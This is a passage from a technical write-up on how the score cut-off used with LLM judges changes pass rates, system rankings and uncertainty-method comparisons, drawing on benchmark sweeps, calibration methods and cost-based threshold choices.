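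The share of right verdicts can be a poor guide when choosing a cut-off for ranking systems. In the thousand-answer example, that share is slightly higher at τ = 3 (82.4% against 82.0%), but Youden's J is higher at τ = 4, so that cut-off preserves more of a real lead. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) tested a similar choice, between judges instead of cut-offs, in 100,000 simulated scenarios with three judges and five models. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it always ranks judges in the same order as J. Selecting a judge by balanced accuracy succeeded in 75.2% of scenarios, with an average loss in ranking accuracy of 0.033. Selecting by plain accuracy succeeded in 67.5%, with an average loss of 0.067.

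When a paper publishes only one pass rate per system, readers can't tell whether a different cut-off would change the order. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, describes the lost information in terms of scores that change without crossing the cut-off. If all of A's threes became ones, its verdicts at τ = 4 would not change, and its pass rate there would still be 50%. But its pass rate at τ = 3 would fall from 80% to 50%, so B would lead at both cut-offs.

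### All the cut-offs on one curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a judge's performance at every cut-off, with one point for each. A point's height is the sensitivity, and its distance from the left edge is the share of incorrect answers that pass, 1 − q0. The ideal point is the top left corner, where every correct answer passes and every incorrect one fails.

For the thousand-answer example, the points are:

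| Cut-off | Incorrect answers that pass (1 − q0) | Correct answers that pass (q1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing passes | 0% | 0% |
| τ = 5 | 4% | 50% |
| τ = 4 | 15% | 80% |
| τ = 3 | 35% | 94% |
| τ = 2 | 60% | 98% |
| τ = 1 | 100% | 100% |

*Graphical presentation of diagnostic information*, an article on medical tests, recommends joining the points on the curve with sloping lines when a test gives ordered categories, as a five-point judge does. It also notes that the curve can help readers choose a cut-off if each point is labelled with its cut-off. Without labels, a reader can see that some cut-off achieves 80% sensitivity with 15% false accepts, but not that this cut-off is 4.

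The area under the curve is the AUROC. It can also be found by comparing the score of every correct answer with that of every incorrect one. In the example, the correct answer has the higher score in 84.2% of these pairs, and the two scores tie in 9.9%. Counting each tie as half a win, as Son and colleagues do, gives an AUROC of 0.89.

The judge's 0.89 is respectable, but it describes the whole curve, so it is the same whether the user picks τ = 3 and reports 70.4% or picks τ = 5 and reports 31.6%.

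The AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, not on their values. For example, three judges could sort the thousand answers into the same five groups but give the groups different scores out of 100.

| Judge | Scores for the five groups, worst to best | AUROC | Pass rate at τ = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 0.89 | 54.0% |
| Generous | 60, 72, 80, 90, 100 | 0.89 | 82.8% |
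| Harsh | 5, 10, 20, 50, 90 | 0.89 | 31.6% |

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) likewise notes that all its results depend only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that keeps the order would leave them unchanged. It therefore doesn't present its scores as probabilities, and says that anyone who needs probabilities would have to add and validate a separate calibration step.

Real judges differ in this way too. In the maths study by Son and colleagues, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-20B had almost the same AUROC (0.695 and 0.690), but the first model's scores clustered near 10 and the second's were spread out. A cut-off that suited one would probably not suit the other. The researchers also gave the GPT-OSS judges two other prompts, one with a scale from 0 to 7 and one asking only whether the solution was correct. When the results were averaged over 64 runs per solution, the different prompts ranked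 the solutions in similar orders, with correlations above 0.9.

Lyu and Thompson found a much larger gap in pass rates between judges that ordered answers equally well. They measured how often a judge put two answers to the same task in the same order as the workers, again counting ties as half. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.595 and a fine-tuned judge 0.596. With τ = 7, Opus accepted 3.0% of the answers and the fine-tuned judge about 90%. Both ordered answers only slightly better than chance, so the comparison provides little evidence about strong judges, but the table of invented judges shows that such a gap is possible even when AUROC is high.

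A low AUROC is more informative than a high one, because it can rule out a good cut-off. If a judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% at some τ, then 90% of the correct answers score at least τ and 90% of the incorrect ones score below it. That puts at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the correct-incorrect pairs in the right order. A judge with an AUROC below 0.81 therefore can't reach 90% on both measures at any cut-off. A judge with an AUROC of 0.95 might, but the user would still have to find the right cut-off.

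*LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) uses AUROC to assess ranking, but when a cut-off will follow it uses other measures, such as how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Someone who only wants a pass rate can test a judge more directly by comparing its pass rate with the true one on labelled answers. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly split their tasks in half, chose a judge on one half and tested it on the other. Judges chosen for ordering answers well missed the workers' acceptance rate by an average of 10.5 points, compared with 5.8 points for judges chosen for matching that rate. The latter were only slightly worse at ordering the answers.

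## How far published results move when the cut-off moves

In the thousand-answer example, raising the cut-off from 2 to 5 lowered the pass rate from 82.8% to 31.6%. Researchers who tried several cut-offs on real scores have found that pass rates move about as far, but rankings of systems change much less.

### Pass marks on everyday tasks

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products, planning a trip or finding a studio to rent. An agent is a language model with software that lets it search the web and write files. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, scored each part of the finished work from 1 to 5. The weighted average of those scores was converted to a percentage, with 5 out of 5 as 100%. An agent passed a task if it scored at least 85% overall and no part scored below 3.

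The main results cover 19 configurations, each a model with particular agent software and settings. Huang and colleagues recalculated every pass rate with overall cut-offs from 75% to 95%, using the same work and scores. The table shows six configurations and the total for all 19. The last row gives the correlation between the ranking of all 19 at each cut-off and their ranking at 85%, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

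| Configuration | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.71 | 75.32 | 54.55 | 33.77 | 11.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 81.82 | 74.03 | 54.55 | 33.77 | 15.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.34 | 50.65 | 42.86 | 29.87 | 11.69 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62.34 | 58.44 | 38.96 | 19.48 | 6.49 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62.34 | 46.75 | 29.87 | 14.29 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Sol with Qwen Code software | 51.95 | 44.16 | 32.47 | 20.78 | 10.39 |
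| All 19 configurations | 53.86 | 44.09 | 31.72 | 18.39 | 7.38 |
| Rank correlation with 85% | 0.974 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.942 | 0.868 |

At the published cut-off, the agents passed 31.72% of the tasks. They would have passed 53.86% with a cut-off ten points lower and 7.38% with one ten points higher. The best configuration's pass rate falls from 86% at the lowest cut-off in the table to 16% at the highest.

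The way the scores add up helps to explain these large steps. Suppose a task has four equally weighted parts. If the judge gives each part a 4, the overall score is 80%, which passes with a cut-off of 80% and fails with 85%. Each part that improves from 4 to 5 adds five percentage points, so the answer needs one 5 to reach 85%, two to reach 90% and three to reach 95%. The real tasks have 4.3 parts on average, with unequal weights, but the same thing probably happens often, since 72% of the marks below 5 were 4s among four high-scoring configurations.

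Variation in the judge's own scoring can also change verdicts. When the judge scored the same 50 runs five times each, a run's score typically varied by about 1.4 points. About a quarter of all the runs in the main results scored at least 80% but less than 90%, so some of the verdicts near 85% would probably flip if the judge rescored the work. The judge also checks claims against live web pages. When it rescored one set of finished work 20 days later, the average had fallen from 69.0% to 63.0% because the pages had changed, which made a fixed cut-off harder to reach.

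The order of the configurations changes much less. Its correlation with the published order is at least 0.94 at cut-offs from 75% to 90%, and either Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1 has the highest pass rate at every cut-off, sometimes in a tie. With 19 configurations, a correlation of 0.942 means that a configuration typically moves about two places. At 95%, the correlation is 0.868, which means a typical move of about three places. Two configurations pass no tasks at that cut-off, and the order of the rest depends on a handful of tasks.

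Some models that rank next to each other swap places when the cut-off moves. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol are tied at a cut-off of 75%. GPT-6 Sol leads by 7.8 points (six tasks) at 80% but trails by 3.9 points (three tasks) at 85%. The order reverses because GPT-6 Sol has 15 tasks that pass at 80% but not at 85%, while GPT-5.6 Sol has six.

In the published pass rates, 18 of the 171 possible pairs of configurations reverse their order at some point as the cut-off moves from 75% to 90%. Only two of those pairs have a lead of at least five tasks in each direction. They are the pair just described, and GPT-6 Luna with the Qwen Code version of GPT-6 Sol. With 77 tasks, even leads of that size could be due to chance. In each of the other 153 pairs, the same configuration is ahead or tied at every cut-off in this range.

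The correlations are also high partly because the models differ widely in ability. With the cut-off at 85%, pass rates range from 9.09% to 54.55%, and moving the cut-off is unlikely to reverse a gap of 45 points. The ranking of five closely matched models could be much less stable.

The same scores can lead to opposite conclusions about whether to pay for more reasoning effort, depending on the cut-off. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol at five levels of effort. Going from low to medium effort raised its pass rate by 13.0 points with a cut-off of 75%, but lowered it by 1.3 points with a cut-off of 85%. Going from low to maximum effort raised the pass rate by 15.6 points at 85% and 7.8 points at 90%, but at 95% the model passed one fewer task.

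*EverydayBench* measures both objective requirements and quality. Software checks requirements such as arithmetic and file structure, and a model compares factual claims with the web pages that the agent cites. The judge receives these findings but also rates quality, such as whether a recommendation makes the trade-offs clear to the user, so there is no base rate that could show whether a pass rate of 54% or 32% is nearer the truth. Questions with one short right answer probably produce fewer middling scores, so their pass rates should move less when the cut-off moves.

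### Two other sweeps

*Perception or Prejudice* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines three cut-offs into a single verdict. The study showed 27 models short videos of people talking. Each model had to rate the person on five personality traits, explain the ratings, and answer multiple-choice questions about what the video showed. A model succeeded on a video if it got at least half of the traits and at least half of the questions right, and if an LLM judge gave its explanation an average of at least 7 out of 10. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest success rate, 33.5%.

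The researchers then tried three values for each of the three cut-offs, 27 combinations in all. The ranking of the models always had a correlation of at least 0.925 with the published ranking. The top three proprietary models and the top three open ones stayed the same in 21 combinations. In the other six, the judge's cut-off was 8 out of 10, where the best success rate fell to about 4.7%.

Only 18 of the 27 combinations in this test were different. A model can only get a whole number of the five traits right, so cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.6 both require three traits and give identical verdicts. Seven of the models succeeded on fewer than 1% of the videos under the published rule. They would probably stay near the bottom under most rules, which helps to keep the correlation high.

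The drop to 4.7% is less surprising given that the judge scored even the best models' explanations at only about 6.65 out of 10 on average, well below the cut-off of 8. This was the only one of the three cut-offs that applied to a judge's score, and explanations of someone's personality have no single right answer.

The shifts were much smaller in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, where Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find the wrong parts of a solution. The detector scores every token from 0 to 1, with higher scores for tokens that are more likely to be wrong. GPT-5 and o3 provided the reference labels, which are also scores, so the comparison needs a cut-off for each set of scores, normally 0.5 for both. The result is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged tokens that are wrong and the share of wrong tokens that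 the detector flags.

Min and colleagues moved one cut-off at a time to 0.45 or 0.55. The largest shift in F1 on each of four maths and science benchmarks was between 0.64 and 1.66 points. On FinQA, a set of finance questions, it was 3.37 points. They conclude that their evaluation is not sensitive to the exact values. That is reasonable for cut-offs close to 0.5, but they tested only a tenth of the scale.

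It also covered only one detector, so it can't show whether comparisons between detectors would hold. On the Math-500 benchmark, the four sizes of the detector scored between 63.64 and 64.61, a smaller difference than the 1.08 points by which changing the cut-off moved the largest one's score. With both cut-offs at 0.5, the largest scored 64.55 in the main results but 60.73 in the sweep, so some other difference between the two evaluations evidently mattered more than a small change in the cut-off.

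The researchers also report AUROC, which they present as independent of the cut-off. It needs no cut-off on the detector's scores, but the reference labels still depend on one.

### When the verdicts grade a predictor of mistakes

The cut-off on the labels is a particular problem in research on methods that predict when a language model is wrong. In this research, as in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, an answer counts as correct if its correctness score passes a cut-off. The AUROC then measures how reliably a method gives incorrect answers a higher uncertainty than correct ones.

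Moving the cut-off changes which answers the method is supposed to flag. In this invented example, two methods assess the same four answers.

| Answer | Correctness score | Uncertainty from method A | Uncertainty from method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 0.6 | 4 | 2 |
| Third | 0.3 | 3 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0.0 | 2 | 4 |

With τ = 0.9, only the first answer is correct. Method A gives it the lowest uncertainty, so its AUROC is 1. Method B gives it a lower uncertainty than only one of the three incorrect answers, so its AUROC is 0.33. With τ = 0.2, only the fourth answer is incorrect, and the results are reversed. The cut-off determines which method gets the higher AUROC because method A is better at recognising perfect answers and method B is better at recognising very poor ones.

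Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared six methods on 11,322 TriviaQA questions that GPT-3.5 had answered. They used ROUGE-L as the correctness score, and both the model and the score are now old. One method was negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model assigns its own reply a low probability. It looked worse than the others with a ROUGE-L cut-off below 0.2 and better than all of them with a cut-off above 0.8.

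On TriviaQA, most correctness scores were close to 0 or 1. Many more fell in between on Meadow, a more open-ended dataset, so the choice of cut-off matters more there. But the order of the methods changed with the cut-off on TriviaQA too, so using short factual questions doesn't remove the problem.

### A measure without a cut-off

Huang and colleagues proposed an alternative, the rank-calibration error, which uses the correctness scores directly. The idea is that answers with lower uncertainty should have higher correctness scores on average. The calculation has four steps:

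1. Sort the answers by uncertainty and divide them into groups of equal size.
2. Find the average correctness score and the average uncertainty of each group.
3. For each group, find the share of the other groups with the same or lower uncertainty, and the share with the same or higher correctness.
4. Take the difference between those two shares, ignoring its sign, and average the differences over all the groups.

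Suppose there are five groups, and their average correctness, from the least uncertain group to the most, is 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. For the second group, one of the other four groups is less uncertain (a share of 0.25), but two have higher average correctness (0.5), so the difference is 0.25. For the third group, two are less uncertain and one has higher average correctness, so the difference is also 0.25. The other three groups have differences of 0. The error is the average of the five differences, (0.25 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.10. A perfect order gives 0, and a method whose groups all have the same average correctness gives 0.5.

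For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the error was 0.038 for negative log-likelihood and 0.151 for a method based on how much the model's repeated replies differ. This comparison does not use a correctness cut-off, so changing the cut-off cannot reverse it.

The measure uses only the order of the groups, so swapping neighbours with averages of 0.80 and 0.79 counts as much as swapping neighbours with averages of 0.80 and 0.30. It also depends on the correctness score, so a score that misjudges the answers will still mislead without a cut-off. For Llama-2-chat on SQuAD, another question-answering dataset, one method's error was 0.067 with a score based on similarity of meaning and 0.292 with METEOR, a measure of word overlap.

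### Overlap scores against judges and people

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested how misleading ROUGE-L, the usual correctness score, is. They kept the common cut-off of 0.3 and compared the resulting verdicts with those of GPT-4o-mini, which classed each answer directly as correct, incorrect or a refusal. The table gives the AUROC of six detection methods under both sets of verdicts, for answers by two small open models to questions from Natural Questions.

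| Method | What it uses | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, judge | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | internal representations | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Eigenscore | internal representations of several replies | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Perplexity | token probabilities in one reply | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | variety of meanings in several replies | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
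| Length-normalised entropy | token probabilities in several replies | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.521 | 0.605 |
| LogDet | internal representations of one reply | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.511 | 0.515 |

eRank is the best method for both models with the ROUGE-L verdicts. With the judge's verdicts, semantic entropy is the best for both, and eRank drops to second for Mistral and fourth for Llama.

Janiak and colleagues describe the change in perplexity's AUROC on Mistral's answers as a drop of 45.9%, but they divided the difference by the lower score. Measured from the higher score, the drop from 0.852 to 0.584 is 31%. Even so, perplexity lost about three-quarters of its advantage over chance (0.5). In contrast, the AUROC of semantic entropy on Llama's answers to TriviaQA rose from 0.769 to 0.832.

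To find out which verdicts were better, three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers. ROUGE-L and the judge each marked as wrong 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. However, only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L rejected were wrong, compared with 74% for the judge, so most of ROUGE-L's rejections in this sample were false rejects. The researchers deliberately included cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE-L probably does better on ordinary answers.

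Replacing ROUGE-L with a judge changes the grading method, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from the 0.3 cut-off. Some evidence suggests that the cut-off contributed. Across three datasets, ROUGE-L scores predicted the judge's verdicts with an average AUROC of 0.878 for Llama's answers and 0.825 for Mistral's. The scores therefore ranked the answers fairly well, and a different cut-off might have produced fewer false rejects.

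### Length as a shared bias

The false rejects follow from the ROUGE-L formula, which gives a correct reply a low score when it is much longer than the reference answer. If a reply of n words contains the whole reference answer of r words in the right order, its score is 2r / (n + r). The reply "She was born in the city of York" has eight words and the reference "York" has one, so the reply scores 2/9, or 0.22, and fails with τ = 0.3 even though it is correct. To pass, a correct reply can have at most five words if the reference has one word, and at most eleven if it has two.

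Some detection methods also depend on length. Every token has a probability below 1, so each extra token lowers the probability of the whole reply and raises its negative log-likelihood. A long correct reply therefore tends to get both a high uncertainty and, because of the cut-off, the verdict "incorrect". The method then appears to have predicted an error, even though the reply is correct. This could help explain why negative log-likelihood did so well with strict cut-offs in the experiment on GPT-3.5.

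Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested for this bias with seven correctness scores, six detection methods, four models and four datasets. The ranking of the methods changed with the correctness score. A trivial method that uses only the length of the reply as its measure of uncertainty was competitive with the real methods under scores based on overlap or similarity, but came last under LLM judges.

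Four people labelled each of 450 answers for the same study. LLM judges agreed best with these labels, while some of the other scores agreed no better than chance. Santilli and colleagues attribute the poor agreement to cut-offs that did not suit the models and tasks. Earlier papers had used cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 on different scores, although a few had tried a range from 0.1 to 1.0.

One overlap score did fairly well. It measures only how much of the reference appears in the reply, so extra words don't lower it. With a cut-off of 1, the reply must contain the whole reference. The sentence about York would pass, but a reply that listed York, London and Leeds would pass too, so the researchers still prefer a judge.

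However, length can sometimes help predict mistakes. When Janiak and colleagues gave the models five example answers first and used the judge's verdicts, the average length of several replies predicted Mistral's mistakes almost as well as semantic entropy did (0.713 versus 0.732). Mistral's wrong answers really were longer. The two papers used different models and prompts, and wrong answers may be longer in some settings but not in others. A method that responds to length can therefore be useful, but we can't measure how useful it is with verdicts that also depend on length.

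### Random errors and chosen verdicts

Errors in the verdicts don't always favour one method over another. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, considered verdicts that flip at random with probability p. The AUROC that the researcher measures is then:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If 10% of the verdicts flip, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have 0.74, and one with 0.70 appears to have 0.66. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, but the better method stays ahead. The formula is exact when half the answers are correct. At other base rates the gap shrinks by a different amount, but the order still holds as long as fewer than half the verdicts flip.

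A badly placed cut-off changes the verdicts only on answers whose scores lie between it and a better one. Those answers may share a feature, such as length. If they do, methods that respond to that feature gain or lose more than the others.

To test how much selective choices could improve a method's ranking, Ielanskyi and colleagues chose the correctness score and settings, including the cut-off, that most favoured each method. They compared how often each method then finished in the top three with how often it did so when they averaged the results from several LLM judges. Perplexity's top-three rate rose from 12.5% with the averaged results to 44.4% with the favourable choices. The rate for answer length alone rose from 31.2% to 56.2%. Thirteen of the 14 methods gained. These figures are close to the most that a selective researcher could achieve, and they are not evidence that anyone has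 done this.

The paper recommends calculating a method's AUROC separately with each of several judges and averaging them. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04, which is as large as the gap between semantic entropy and perplexity for Llama in the table above. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation. Averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share. The paper also suggests using tasks such as code generation, where software can check the answer exactly.

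### Why some comparisons survive

Rankings of systems often stay the same when the cut-off changes, because a higher cut-off lowers every system's pass rate and large differences in ability usually show up at each level. The pass rates themselves can change a lot. The same scores can mean that an agent completes 86%, 55% or 12% of everyday tasks, depending on the cut-off, so a pass rate means little if the cut-off isn't reported.

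Moving the cut-off is more likely to change the ranking of detection methods than the ranking of systems. It changes which answers count as correct, which can help one method and hurt another, and the differences between methods are often small. A claim that one method beats another therefore needs support from more than one set of verdicts. McCabe and Huang tested SENECA this way by repeating their comparison with a judge that answers only yes or no.

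## Calibrating the scores and choosing a cut-off from labelled answers

People who know the right answers can label a sample of replies as correct or incorrect. This sample, called a calibration set, shows how often replies with a given score are correct. The best cut-off depends on which mistakes matter most, and can be very uncertain if the calibration set is small.

### How often each score is right

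The simplest way to calibrate a judge is to tabulate the share of answers at each score that are correct. The table below does this for the thousand-answer example. Its last column shows the scores that the "generous" judge gave to the same five groups of answers.

| Score | Answers | Share correct | Generous judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 172 | 7% | 60 |
| 2 | 124 | 19% | 72 |
| 3 | 164 | 51% | 80 |
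| 4 | 224 | 80% | 90 |
| 5 | 316 | 95% | 100 |

Only 19% of the answers that the generous judge scores at 72 are correct, so reading that score as a 72% chance of being right greatly overstates the chance. Replacing the 72 with 0.19 gives a calibrated score, which can be read directly as the probability that an answer is correct.

A reliability diagram plots the same information, with the judge's score on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the points lie on the diagonal. If the first judge's scores of 1 to 5 become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, as on UQLM's five-point template, all its points are within seven percentage points of the diagonal. The generous judge's lowest point is 53 percentage points below the diagonal.

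Calibration changes the values of the scores but not their order, so it doesn't make the judge any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A table works well for five scores and a thousand labels. But if 300 labels are spread evenly over the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, each score has about three. With three labels, the share correct can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Two common methods avoid this by also using the labels at other scores.

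Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct. Where the labelled answers contradict this for neighbouring scores, it pools those scores. Suppose 7 of the 10 answers that scored 70 are correct, but only 5 of the 10 that scored 75. The method pools the two groups and gives both a probability of 12/20, or 60%. The calibrated probability therefore rises in steps and never falls as the score increases. A cut-off on the calibrated scale can't separate two scores that have the same calibrated value.

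Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, fits a smooth S-shaped curve instead:

r(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·s)))

Here r(s) is the probability that an answer with score s is correct, and the labels determine a and b. In the thousand-answer example, a = −4.15 and b = 1.4 give 6%, 21%, 51%, 81% and 95%, all close to the actual shares. The fit will be worse if the true relationship has a different shape, for instance if the share correct barely changes between scores of 0 and 90 and then jumps.

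With few labels, the simpler curve is usually safer. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared several methods on the combined verdicts of panels of judges and found Platt scaling the most robust default. Isotonic regression had an error close to zero on every dataset, which the paper marks as overfitting, meaning the curve matched the labels it was fitted to too closely. The paper links this to inputs with only a few distinct values. Having few values needn't be a problem in itself on a five-point scale, though, if each score has as many labels as in the example.

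*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for quality ratings from 1 to 5. With 100 labelled answers, a simple linear correction reproduced the distribution of the reference scores better than a flexible neural method, and was about as accurate on individual answers. With 1,500, the flexible method did better on every measure. The paper tested ratings, not verdicts, so the number of labelled answers that makes a flexible method worthwhile may be different for a cut-off.

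Calibration can also narrow the range of scores. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three LLM judges marked diagnoses more strictly than a panel of experts. The researchers used about 330 of the panel's evaluations to fit an isotonic curve for each judge on each of four criteria, such as clinical reasoning and patient safety. The curves raised all the judges' scores, but the scale still ended at 5, so the range shrank. A cut-off chosen for the raw scores would pass more answers after calibration. The calibrated scores matched the panel's average by construction, so that match is not evidence that the judges are accurate.

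### What a mistake costs

Suppose an answer has a probability r of being correct. Passing it leads to a false accept with probability 1 − r, and failing it leads to a false reject with probability r. If a false accept costs c_FA and a false reject costs c_FR, passing is the cheaper choice on average when:

(1 − r) · c_FA ≤ r · c_FR

Rearranging gives the lowest probability at which an answer should pass:

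r ≥ c_FA / (c_FA + c_FR)

If a false accept and a false reject are equally bad, an answer should pass when it is at least 50% likely to be correct. In the example, 51% of the answers that scored 3 are correct, so the cut-off is τ = 3. If a false accept is twice as bad as a false reject, the required probability rises to 2/3. A score of 3 is then too low, so the cut-off becomes τ = 4.

If every mistake has a weight of 1, the weighted total is 176 at τ = 3 and 180 at τ = 4, so τ = 3 is slightly better. If each false accept has a weight of 2 instead, the totals become 316 and 240, so τ = 4 is better.

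Sometimes no cut-off is strict enough. A pharmacy that sends answers about doses directly to patients might decide that a false accept is 20 times as bad as a false reject. It should then accept an answer only if the probability that it is correct is at least 20/21, or 95.2%. Even for a score of 5, that probability is only 94.9%, so on these numbers the pharmacy shouldn't let this judge pass anything without a further check.

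The rule needs calibrated probabilities. Someone who wanted to pass only answers that are at least two-thirds likely to be correct might set τ = 67. With the generous judge, that cut-off would pass the answers that scored 72, although four in five of them are wrong.

### What common criteria assume

Researchers rarely state the costs of the two mistakes. They often choose the cut-off with the highest F1 instead. For a judge's verdicts, F1 combines precision (the share of passed answers that are correct) and sensitivity, which is also called recall:

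F1 = 2 × correct answers that pass / (all correct answers + all passes)

In the example, the best cut-off by F1 is 3. At τ = 4, F1 is 0.842. Lowering the cut-off to 3 accepts 164 more answers, 84 of them correct, which adds 168 to the numerator and 164 to the denominator and raises F1 to 0.865. Lowering it again to 2 adds only 48 to the numerator and 124 to the denominator, so F1 falls to 0.824.

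More generally, letting another score pass raises F1 if the share correct at that score is more than half the current F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the required share is never above 50%. Choosing a cut-off by F1 therefore treats a false accept as no more serious than a false reject, and usually as less serious. In the example, the required share is about 43%, as the cost rule would give if a false accept were about three-quarters as serious as a false reject.

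Another common criterion is the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks cut-offs in the same order as Youden's J. Letting the threes pass raises sensitivity by 14 points (84 of the 600 correct answers) but lowers specificity by 20 points (80 of the 400 incorrect ones), so the sum is higher at τ = 4. With this criterion, a score should pass only if its share of correct answers is higher than the base rate (the share among all answers).

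| Aim | Share correct that a score needs | Cut-off in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost, equal costs | 50% | 3 |
| Lowest cost, false accept twice as costly | 67% | 4 |
| Highest F1 | half the highest F1, here 43% | 3 |
| Highest sensitivity plus specificity | the base rate, here 60% | 4 |

The last criterion makes sense for comparing systems, because a higher J preserves more of one system's real lead over another. But it can give strange verdicts on individual answers. If 90% of all answers were correct, it would mark every answer with a given score as incorrect even if 85% of the answers with that score were correct.

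None of these criteria aims for an accurate pass rate, and in the example no cut-off produces one.

Someone who only needs the overall share of correct answers can skip the cut-off and average the calibrated probabilities over all answers. In the example, this means multiplying the number of answers at each score by the share correct at that score. The products add up to 600 out of 1,000, which must match the labelled count because the shares come from the same labels.

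The result depends on which quantity the calibration predicts. Lyu and Thompson first calibrated their judges to predict the workers' average rating, which removed nearly all the bias in the average. But when they applied the cut-off of 7 to the calibrated scores, the share of acceptable answers was still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points.

For example, suppose a judge gives ten answers the same score, and workers rate seven of them 7 and three of them 3. The calibrated score is the average rating, 5.8, so all ten answers fail a cut-off of 7, although seven are acceptable. Lyu and Thompson got much better results by calibrating the probability that a worker would rate an answer 7 or higher. The error in the overall share was then at most 0.1 points.

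However, the researchers did about equally well when they ignored the judge and used a constant, the acceptance rate in the labelled data. So a calibrated judge can match the overall rate even if its scores contain no information about individual answers. These judges' calibrated scores contained a little, explaining at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings.

The same caution applies to quantile matching, which *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) adapts from educational testing. The method converts a judge's score at a given percentile to the human score at the same percentile. For verdicts, if people marked 60% of answers as correct, the cut-off would pass the top 60% of the judge's scores. But a judge that scored at random would also have a 60% pass rate.

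### A cut-off fitted to 100 labels

*ObjexMT* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) fitted its cut-off to labelled answers, which is better than copying one. The paper includes enough detail to show how uncertain a fitted cut-off can be.

Each model in the benchmark reads a conversation and writes one sentence stating what the user really wants. A judge, GPT-4.1, compares this sentence with the reference answer and gives a similarity score from 0 to 1. It also rates the match as exact, high, moderate or low. The sentence counts as correct if its score reaches the cut-off.

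In the first version of the paper, the researchers had 100 labelled answers, 39 correct and 61 wrong. F1 was highest at a cut-off of τ = 0.61. To see how much this depended on the particular 100 answers, they used a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original one, with repeats allowed, and refits the cut-off on each. The interval for τ ran from 0.45 to 0.90, almost half the scale.

They also reported a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.717 at the fitted cut-off. The number of false accepts follows from these figures:

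1. A recall of 0.974 means that 38 of the 39 correct answers passed.
2. A precision of 0.717 means that those 38 were 71.7% of all passes, so 53 answers passed.
3. The other 15 passes were false accepts.

The judge therefore passed 15 of the 61 wrong answers, or 25%. With so few wrong answers, the 95% interval is wide, from about 16% to 37%.

GPT-4.1's own answers had a pass rate of 16.7% on Attack600, one of the benchmark's three datasets. If the judge passed 25% of wrong answers there too, the pass rate would be at least 25% even if every answer were wrong. So the judge must have passed a smaller share of the wrong answers on this dataset, perhaps because they were more obviously wrong than those in the calibration set. But if the true share was near 16%, the low end of the interval, almost all the passes could be false accepts. The 100 labels aren't enough to determine how much of the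 16.7% comes from correct answers. Using the judge's own categories instead of the cut-off would have given a pass rate of 14.2%.

For a later version, Kim and colleagues had two experts label 300 answers with the same four categories. "Exact" and "high" counted as correct, so the human labels also depend on a cut-off, between "high" and "moderate" similarity. They tried every τ from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 and chose 0.66, where F1 was 0.891, recall was 0.970, and precision had risen to 0.824.

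Calculating the false-accept rate from these two figures also requires the share of answers that were correct. The judge passed about 13% of the wrong answers if 39% of the 300 answers were correct, as in the first version, and about 21% if half were. Anyone who reports precision and recall for a fitted cut-off should therefore also report how many of the labelled answers were correct.

The benchmark's main results also leave out the uncertainty about the cut-off. The later version reports an accuracy of 61.2% for the best model, Kimi K2, with a 95% interval from 59.4% to 63.0%. This interval reflects how much the accuracy might vary with a different sample of 2,817 conversations if the judge and τ stayed the same. If another cut-off were right, the accuracy could be well outside this interval.

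A wide interval for τ matters only if many answers score inside it, though. GPT-4.1's pass rate on Attack600 was 16.7% in the first version and 16.2% in the later one. If its scores were the same in both, very few of them lie between 0.61 and 0.66. That range is only a small part of the interval, but the rest is easy to check by counting the scores in it, which requires no new labels.

### Fitting, testing and choosing what to label

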